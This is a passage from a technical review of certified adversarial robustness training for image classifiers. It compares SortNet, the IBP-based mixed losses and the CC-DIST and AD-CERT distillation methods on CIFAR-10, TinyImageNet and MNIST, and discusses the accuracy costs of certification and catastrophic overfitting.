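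SortNet had 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% natural accuracy. The best MTL-IBP network in the Pareto search had 35.74% and 51.87%, so SortNet is ahead by 4.7 and 3.0 points. This lead is much larger than any difference between IBP and the mixed losses at this radius, and SortNet doesn't need branch and bound.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a still higher certified accuracy, 41.78%, for a SortNet trained with additional images from a generative model. The extra images raised certified accuracy to 41.32%, and removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised it to 41.78%. Natural accuracy was almost unchanged at 54.75%. The mixed-loss networks used only the original training images, so they aren't directly comparable with this network, but the 2022 SortNet was already well ahead of them without extra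 data.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless claim that interval-based methods universally outperform other approaches, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* states that all recent leading methods are based on interval bounds. SortNet at 8/255 is an exception to both claims. The claims hold up better on other benchmarks and against other competitors. On ImageNet64, SortNet is behind CC-IBP. Randomized smoothing is also far behind on CIFAR-10, where the best figures Mao and colleagues quote for a recent version are 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

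The methods other than SortNet all reach about 35% at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues describe progress at large radii as stalled. SortNet's score shows that at least five more points are possible on this dataset, so the limit probably comes from training convolutional networks with interval bounds, which all the other methods do.

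## Adding a robust teacher network to a mixed loss

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to imitate the outputs or internal activations of a teacher network, as well as to predict the labels.

Distillation is often used to compress a large network into a small one, but in certified training the teacher can be the same size as the student. The teacher only has to withstand attacks, so it can be more accurate than a network that must also be verifiable. One teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 88.23% natural accuracy, almost 7 points more than its student, but a verifier could certify its robustness on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The hope is that the student gains some of this accuracy while the interval bounds in its own loss keep it verifiable.

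Two papers from 2026 test this idea. The CC-DIST method matches the teacher's features, and AD-CERT matches its class probabilities.

### How CC-DIST works

Alessandro De Palma, first author on *Expressive Losses*, introduced CC-DIST in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* in February 2026. The teacher is a CNN7 trained against a ten-step PGD attack, for 100 epochs on TinyImageNet and 30 on the other datasets. It stays fixed while the student trains. The features are the inputs to the last layer, 512 values in the usual CNN7.

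For each training image, CC-DIST adds a distillation term R to the CC-IBP loss:

1. Attack the student and record its features hⱼ at the attacked image.
2. Bound each feature over the full box with IBP. This gives an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ].
3. Shrink each interval towards hⱼ. The new ends are (1 − α)hⱼ + αlⱼ and (1 − α)hⱼ + αuⱼ.
4. Compute the teacher's features tⱼ on the clean image.
5. For each feature, take the squared distance from tⱼ to the further end of the shrunken interval. R is the sum of these distances.

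The complete loss is

CC-IBP loss + β · R, with β = 5/w,

where w is the number of features. The second term is therefore five times the average squared distance per feature.

CC-IBP and R use the same α. In toy network A, the features are z₁ and z₂, and an attack that ends at (1, 1) gives them the values 2 and 0. Each feature has the interval [0, 2]. With α = 0.25, the intervals shrink to [1.5, 2] and [0, 0.5]. The upper ends give d = 2 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0, which is the mixed logit difference that CC-IBP uses. De Palma proves that the two match whenever the last layer is linear, so both parts of the loss use the same small box of features.

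If the teacher's features are 1 and 0, then R is 1 at α = 0, 1.25 at α = 0.25 and 5 at α = 1. R behaves like an expressive loss because, as α grows, it rises continuously from a lower bound to an upper bound on the largest feature distance that an allowed perturbation can cause. As with CC-IBP, this holds only if the attack stays in the box, and at 2/255 the attack can leave it.

### Results with and without the teacher

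De Palma compared CC-DIST with CC-IBP by setting β to zero in the same code, so both used the same student architecture, training schedule and verifier (OVAL, with 600 seconds per image). The table gives means over six runs, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, CC-DIST | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
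| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 34.89 ± 0.39 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 26.45 ± 0.24 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

The gains in natural accuracy exceed the variation between seeds on every benchmark. The gains in certified accuracy do too, except at 8/255. This is better evidence than most papers in this field offer, because the baseline is retrained and the runs are repeated.

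CC-DIST, including its teacher, took about 17% longer to train than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, 40% longer on ImageNet64 and 70% longer on TinyImageNet. De Palma didn't test whether CC-IBP would have improved with the extra time. He also chose among several teachers by how well their students did on the evaluation images, an advantage that CC-IBP couldn't have. This selection probably inflates the gains slightly, but he kept β fixed across benchmarks and didn't retune α on CIFAR-10. The students also took an estimated 55% to 75% longer to verify.

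On ImageNet64, a smaller α seems to have helped more than the teacher. De Palma lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005 for both methods. Without a teacher, CC-IBP's natural accuracy was 6.8 points above the figure in *Expressive Losses*, and its certified accuracy was 1.7 points above. Adding the teacher raised natural accuracy by another 2.2 points and certified accuracy by another 0.6. The new network also had a wider second-to-last layer, which may explain part of the gain without a teacher.

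Distillation also works with other losses. Over four runs each, it raised the natural accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 1.8 points at 2/255 and by 2.7 to 3.1 points on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points, though only MTL-IBP's gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved significantly.

### What the student needs from the teacher

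De Palma also tried variants of CC-DIST on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Variant | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Student features from the attacked image only | 81.74% | 64.22% |
| Student features from the clean image only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
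| Logits instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Teacher trained without attacks | 81.48% | 62.52% |

Ordinary distillation on clean images does as well as the full method at this radius, so the interval bounds in R seem to contribute very little. This isn't surprising, since α = 0.01 shrinks the intervals to a hundredth of their original width. At 8/255, where α is 0.5, the variants with the same teacher also came within about half a point of one another.

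The teacher's robustness matters more. With a teacher trained without attacks, the student had the same natural accuracy but 2.1 points less certified accuracy, which put it below CC-IBP. A more accurate teacher isn't always better. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher, which had 47.18% natural accuracy, with a residual network that had 50.90%. The student's natural accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03% and its certified accuracy from 27.40% to 26.09%. The residual network had trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so a longer schedule might change this.

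The distillation strength, β, also has to be tuned. As β increased at 2/255, natural and adversarial accuracy rose steadily, but certified accuracy rose and then fell, because a student that copies the teacher too closely becomes hard to certify, like the teacher.

### How AD-CERT works

AD-CERT, which Matteo Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026 in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, is a simpler method. Let pᵢ be the probability that the teacher gives class i on the clean image, and qᵢ the probability that the student gives it on the attacked image. The loss is

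(1 − α) · Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α · (IBP loss).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label in the attack term.

Melis and colleagues show how this changes the training target. With an ordinary label, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, so training never stops pushing for a larger lead. With the teacher's probabilities, the best logit difference for a wrong class i is finite:

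dᵢ = ln(pᵢ/p_y), where y is the true class.

If the teacher gives 90% to "cat", 9% to "dog" and 1% to "truck", the attack term is lowest when the "dog" logit is 2.3 below the "cat" logit and the "truck" logit is 4.5 below it. The IBP loss still uses the ordinary label, so it favors a larger lead, though its weight is usually small.

AD-CERT isn't expressive in the strict sense, since its loss at α = 0 is the distillation term instead of the adversarial loss. The distillation term can exceed the IBP loss. Suppose there are two classes, and on the attacked image the теacher assigns the true class a probability of 40% while the student assigns it 99%. The adversarial loss is then 0.01, and the IBP loss is also close to 0.01 if the interval bounds are nearly exact, but the distillation term is 2.09.

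### The claim of the best certified accuracy

Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in all five standard settings. Their table lists these scores:

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, natural | AD-CERT, certified | Best earlier method listed | Its natural | Its certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% |
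| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | CC-DIST | 43.78% | 27.88% |

The leads on MNIST amount to one and three test images, far less than the variation between seeds. On the other three benchmarks, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than that of CC-DIST's published single run, but its natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. The two methods may differ only in how they trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy.

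On TinyImageNet, the claim doesn't hold once the Pareto search by Kaulen and colleagues is included. Their search, which used no teacher, found a SABR network that beats AD-CERT in both standard and certified accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network with 2.5 points more certified accuracy. They trained hundreds of networks, so these results are better evidence of the value of tuning than of the merits of the losses.

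The teacher's contribution is also less clear than in CC-DIST. At 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy over three seeds, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP, but the MTL-IBP runs had a standard deviation of 0.90 points. The MTL-IBP runs in *CTBENCH* varied less and averaged 35.23%, so the gain is probably real but small. Melis and colleagues report no repeated runs for the other benchmarks.

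### The direct comparison

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST in the *CTBENCH* library, using the same teacher, architecture, student training schedule and verifier (α,β-CROWN) as for AD-CERT. The table shows their results next to De Palma's own averages. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Benchmark | Method | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
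|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-DIST, retrained | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| | CC-DIST, De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-DIST, retrained | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| | CC-DIST, De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
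| | CC-DIST, retrained | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |
| | CC-DIST, De Palma | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

AD-CERT leads the retrained CC-DIST by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and 4.1 points on TinyImageNet. Its leads over De Palma's averages for CC-DIST are only 0.8 and 0.1 points. The retrained networks have about the same natural and adversarial accuracy as the originals, so they are probably about as robust but harder to certify. Something in the common setup evidently lowered CC-DIST's certified accuracy.

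The settings are one possible cause, because all methods used those chosen for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, these settings gave the clean loss a weight of 30% and doubled the attack radius, while De Palma did neither. At 2/255, the main settings were nearly the same as in the original, so the remaining candidate is the teacher. De Palma had selected his teachers for CC-DIST, whereas the common setup used ready-made ones from *CTBENCH*. His TinyImageNet teacher was also unusually easy to certify for a network trained only against attacks, with 17.4% of the first 500 images certified.

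Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, including of the teacher, could narrow the gap. They tested four teachers, and AD-CERT had 0.8 to 1.5 points more certified accuracy than CC-DIST with each. But they ran this test only at 8/255, where the gap was already small. Three seeds at that radius gave 35.78% for AD-CERT and 34.68% for CC-DIST, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.32 points, so in their setup AD-CERT's lead at 8/255 is larger than the seed variation. The much larger gaps on the other two benchmarks come from single runs of a version of CC-DIST that performs well below the published one.

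### Does the distillation term need to be expressive?

Melis and colleagues suggest that tying distillation closely to the formal definition of expressivity may not improve certification. Their comparison of AD-CERT and CC-DIST can't really establish this, because the two methods differ in several ways at once. AD-CERT matches probabilities and replaces the label in the attack term, while CC-DIST matches features and keeps the label.

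De Palma's own experiments support the suggestion better. Plain distillation on clean images did as well as the expressive version at 2/255, and distillation helped IBP-R, whose loss isn't expressive. These results make it doubtful that the distillation term needs to be expressive, but they don't show that expressivity does harm. Both methods also keep an adjustable weight α on the interval bounds, which may be the part of expressivity that matters in practice.

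The two papers also disagree about whether to match the teacher's logits or its features. In De Palma's test at 2/255, matching logits gave about a percentage point less natural and certified accuracy than matching features. However, he matched CC-IBP's mixed logit differences to the teacher's logits and kept the ordinary label loss, so he didn't test AD-CERT's form of logit matching.

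## What mixed losses cost in clean accuracy and resistance to attacks

Papers on certified training mostly compare certified networks with one another, which doesn't show how much accuracy these networks lose relative to uncertified ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an MTL-IBP network classifies 78.82% of clean test images correctly. The same CNN7 architecture reaches 91.27% with ordinary training and 88.67% with training against PGD attacks. The PGD-trained network also withstands known attacks on more images than the MTL-IBP network does.

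### The same network with and without certified training

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with the certified methods and with two adversarial methods, PGD training and EDAC. EDAC is newer and is designed to make robustness carry over better to test images. The table lists natural accuracy first, then adversarial accuracy.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training, natural | PGD | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
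|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.58% / 98.95% | 98.87% / 98.27% | 99.18% / 98.44% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% / 93.83% | 99.51% / 95.02% | 98.54% / 94.30% | 98.74% / 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% / 72.41% | 89.18% / 72.42% | 67.49% / 56.10% | 78.82% / 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% / 35.93% | 78.95% / 42.48% | 48.51% / 35.48% | 54.28% / 36.02% |
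| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% / 33.16% | 46.79% / 33.16% | 26.77% / 19.84% | 35.97% / 28.49% |

On the colour datasets, most of the drop in natural accuracy comes from training for certifiability rather than for robustness alone. At 2/255, PGD training lowers accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. The same successive drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points at 8/255, and 1.2 and 10.8 points on TinyImageNet. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the total drop is only 0.3 points.

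These figures somewhat overstate the minimum drop in accuracy, because Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, which according to Kaulen and colleagues markedly lowered natural accuracy on some benchmarks. At 2/255, a Pareto search by Kaulen and colleagues found SABR and MTL-IBP networks with higher natural and certified accuracy than the *CTBENCH* ones.

The adversarial accuracies come from two attacks. Mao and colleagues tested the PGD and EDAC networks with AutoAttack, which combines multi-step gradient attacks with a random search. For the certified networks, they used PGD together with the verifier MN-BaB's search for adversarial examples. That search would mostly time out on a PGD-trained network. They judge the two attacks to be about equally strong, with the one using MN-BaB slightly stronger on certified networks.

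This doesn't explain the gap at 2/255. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on the published CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks. The best network had 69.33% adversarial accuracy at this radius. CNN7 networks that they trained against a one-step attack alone averaged 74.46%, so the gap is again about five points when the same attack is used on both.

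At 8/255 and on MNIST at ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP has slightly higher adversarial accuracy than PGD training. This doesn't show that certified training is the better defence at large radii, because EDAC is ahead of both, by more than six points on CIFAR-10, and the PGD baseline at 8/255 is weak. On the same architecture, De Palma and colleagues got 40.14% from PGD training with ten attack steps, compared with 35.93% in *CTBENCH*. One difference is that they regularized with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that is common in adversarial training, while Mao and colleagues used the ℓ1 penalty.

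An earlier paper by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), has the same problem. Its main conclusion is that certified training gives lower adversarial accuracy than multi-step adversarial training. Yet in one of its comparisons at 8/255, IBP reached 32.5% and adversarial training 30.2%. According to De Palma and colleagues, the two methods used different schedules and optimizers, and the adversarial baseline was again weak.

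### Catastrophic overfitting

Mixed losses can also improve resistance to attacks when one-step adversarial training fails. Training against a one-step attack such as FGSM takes much less computation than training against PGD, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises sharply.

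FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is close to linear over the box, because it follows the slope at the starting point all the way to a corner. Training can exploit this by bending the loss. Take toy network E, with one input x in [−1, 1], a clean input of 0 and the logit difference

d = 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM with ε = 1 jumps to x = 1, where d = −0.5 and the prediction is correct. It skips x = 0.5, where d = 0.5 and the prediction is wrong. One-step training can reduce its loss further by raising the factor 4, which lowers d at x = 1 but leaves d unchanged at x = 0.5.

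The interval bound on d is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which doesn't depend on the factor 4 because the interval for the ReLU includes zero. Lowering this bound requires a smaller slope or a lower constant, and once the slope drops below 1, d is negative over the whole interval. With an interval term in the loss, training therefore no longer favors hidden errors between the starting point and the corner.

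De Palma and colleagues tested this mostly on PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network that is standard in research on catastrophic overfitting. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone, accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at 8/255 and was zero by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding an interval term with MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii. They used the test images to find the smallest weight on this term that was sufficient, so the experiment shows that prevention is possible but doesn't measure how well it works when the weight is tuned on separate data.

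Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses, works better on deep networks than the other mixed losses. At 24/255, the average IBP loss of an untrained PreActResNet18 is about 2 · 10¹⁶, compared with 9 · 10⁵ for CNN7. The tuned weights on CIFAR-10 were α = 10⁻⁸ for MTL-IBP and 0.02 for Exp-IBP. At full weight, the IBP term of MTL-IBP would start at about 2 · 10⁸, far larger than the adversarial loss, but would shrink to a negligible 10⁻⁶ by the time the IBP loss had fallen to 100. In Exp-IBP, the same initial loss contributes a factor of only (2 · 10¹⁶)^0.02, or about 2.

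In practice both methods raise α and the radius gradually, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When De Palma and colleagues tuned for interval certificates at 8/255, Exp-IBP certified almost 20% of the validation images on this network, while MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR certified practically none. The form of the loss made little difference on CNN7, but it clearly matters on a deeper network with a short schedule.

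N-FGSM, a stronger one-step attack, adds random noise of up to twice the radius before taking its step and doesn't clip the result. On this network, it avoids catastrophic overfitting at small radii but not at 20/255 and above. Adding Exp-IBP to N-FGSM prevented catastrophic overfitting at those larger radii too. At 24/255, the combination reached 13.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.39% for five-step PGD training and 15.83% for ten-step.

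The benefit depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Exp-IBP also prevented the collapse, but with the settings tuned for 24/255 it lowered average adversarial accuracy at smaller radii. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM alone didn't collapse, Exp-IBP added almost nothing, and MTL-IBP seemed to cause catastrophic overfitting at 12/255.

The networks in *Expressive Losses* never overfitted in this way despite a very long attack step, which left open whether the interval bounds had prevented it. In the same study, De Palma and colleagues tested this by training CNN7 against that attack without the interval term. Accuracy under AutoAttack was zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the published mixed-loss networks reach up to 36.50% and 94.02%. The interval bounds therefore did prevent this failure at these radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the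 failure did not occur even without the interval term.

### Does this close the gap to multi-step training?

Mixed losses are more likely to do well with a longer schedule on a shallower network. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and chose α for adversarial accuracy instead of certified accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Radius | Training | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified by intervals |
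|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | N-FGSM | 77.28% | 37.76% | 0% |
| | Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 76.30% | 38.44% | 0% |
| | PGD, 5 steps | 79.81% | 37.32% | 0% |
| | PGD, 10 steps | 77.07% | 40.14% | 0% |
| | IBP | 39.37% | 29.43% | 29.02% |
| 16/255 | N-FGSM | 62.38% | 7.13% | 0% |
| | Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 31.30% | 20.72% | 20.55% |
| | PGD, 5 steps | 64.07% | 18.19% | 0% |
| | PGD, 10 steps | 58.44% | 21.13% | 0% |
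| | IBP | 31.65% | 21.72% | 21.62% |

At 8/255, Exp-IBP with α = 0.005 beats five-step PGD training by about a point and closes a little over a quarter of the gap between N-FGSM and ten-step PGD. That α is a hundredth of the value *Expressive Losses* used for certification at this radius. Natural accuracy stays within a point of ten-step PGD, but the interval certificates disappear. De Palma and colleagues didn't report results from a complete verifier, but branch and bound would probably struggle too, because the network's average IBP loss was about 49,000.

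The pattern reverses at 16/255, where α is 0.75. The network behaves almost like one trained with pure IBP, and interval bounds certify nearly every image that withstands AutoAttack. At 24/255, training with pure IBP gave 16.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.14% for training with ten-step PGD, a difference larger than the variation between runs. This may be a case where provable and practical robustness go together.

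A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% natural accuracy and 10% adversarial accuracy, and its robustness is trivial to prove. The IBP network at 24/255 is less than 7 points more accurate than that under attack. Its natural accuracy is 23.51%, compared with 39.99% for the network trained with ten-step PGD, and both networks are too inaccurate to deploy. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, Exp-IBP reached 3.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step PGD training reached 6.15%. Mixed losses can therefore replace multi-step attacks only on an easy dataset, and mainly at radii where every method does badly.

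### Shared mistakes, sparse activations and corrupted images

Mao and colleagues also found that certified networks have a less fragmented loss surface than other networks, meaning that fewer ReLUs switch on or off near each image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training reduced the share of switching ReLUs to about a third of EDAC's. Less fragmentation makes attacks more reliable, which helps explain why a weak one-step attack is enough in most mixed losses.

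They then tested whether certified networks fail on the same images. For each test image, they counted how many of six certified networks the verifier could prove robust on that image, and compared the counts with those expected from six independent networks of the same certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Certified for none | Expected | Certified for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
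| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The overlap also holds across architectures. At ε = 0.3, IBP training left 771 MNIST images uncertified on a five-layer network and 620 on CNN7. The two sets share 526 images, compared with the 48 expected if they were independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty and that training might improve if easy images were presented first.

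The hypothesis that the networks fail independently is easy to reject, since the same blurry digits are hard for almost any two classifiers. All six methods also use interval bounds and the same training images. Still, misclassification explains only part of the overlap. At ε = 0.3, the most accurate of the six networks misclassifies 126 digits, so it correctly classifies at least 326 of the 452 images on which no network can be proved robust. On CIFAR-10, the overlap is less complete than the table suggests. At ε = 2/255, at least one of the six networks is certifiably robust on 76.5% of the images, 12 percentage points more than the best single network.

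Certified training switches neurons off, but this does not necessarily waste capacity. With ordinary training, 42.99% of CNN7's neurons are active on a clean MNIST image and 35.79% on a CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP did, yet both had higher natural and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, TAPS, MTL-IBP and EDAC kept more neurons active than at ε = 0.1, but IBP did not. An inability to keep more neurons active when the task gets harder may be harmful, and on CIFAR-10 none of the certified methods kept more active at the larger radius.

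Mao and colleagues tested the networks on corrupted images unlike those in their training, using MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the digits, and a similar set for CIFAR-10. Certified training did better than ordinary training on local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but worse on global changes such as brightness and contrast. Adversarial training did better than certified training on added stripes but worse on images reduced to their edges. Networks with higher certified accuracy weren't consistently better on corrupted images.

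This experiment measures accuracy on corrupted images divided by natural accuracy. The division has little effect on comparisons on MNIST, where all the networks have nearly the same natural accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it makes certified networks look better than they are. A network with 54% natural accuracy that keeps nine tenths of it classifies 49% of the corrupted images correctly, while a network with 91% natural accuracy that keeps only six tenths of it classifies 55% correctly.

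### When a proof is worth the cost

The argument for accepting this drop in performance is that only a proof covers attacks nobody has tried. De Palma and colleagues consider testing with AutoAttack sufficient for many practical uses but doubt that it is enough for safety-critical ones. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* mentions autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Where the task is as easy as MNIST at ε = 0.1, the choice is simple, because over 98% of the images can be proved robust with a drop in accuracy of a few tenths of a point.

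On harder images, the objection to mixed losses is that they are certain to add errors, while their benefit is hypothetical. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* misclassifies 985 more clean test images out of 10,000 than the PGD network. It is also less accurate under known attacks, so it would do worse on any mixture of clean and attacked images unless a much better attack appeared. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 64.41%, so a new attack would have to lower the PGD network's accuracy under attack from 72.41% by at least 8 points before the MTL-IBP network was sure to be more robust.

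Even if an attack always fooled the PGD network, the certified network would make fewer errors overall only if attackers manipulated more than about 13% of the inputs. It would guarantee 64.41% accuracy on attacked images, compared with zero for the PGD network, but would be 9.85 points less accurate on the others. The 13% threshold assumes all errors are equally bad. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 0.15%, and the certified network becomes the better choice for a system under even occasional attack.

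The proof also covers only a narrow set of changes. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign isn't limited to 2/255 per pixel, and Mao and colleagues list patch attacks among the threats their benchmark leaves out. Interval methods don't extend easily to other limits either. To cover all changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1, a common setting in randomized smoothing, a box would have to let every pixel range from black to white, and no useful network could be certified over such a box. A guarantee against tiny independent pixel changes is therefore most useful when an attacker can alter pixels directly, for instance in a digital image on its way to the classifier, and when the system can wait for the verifier.
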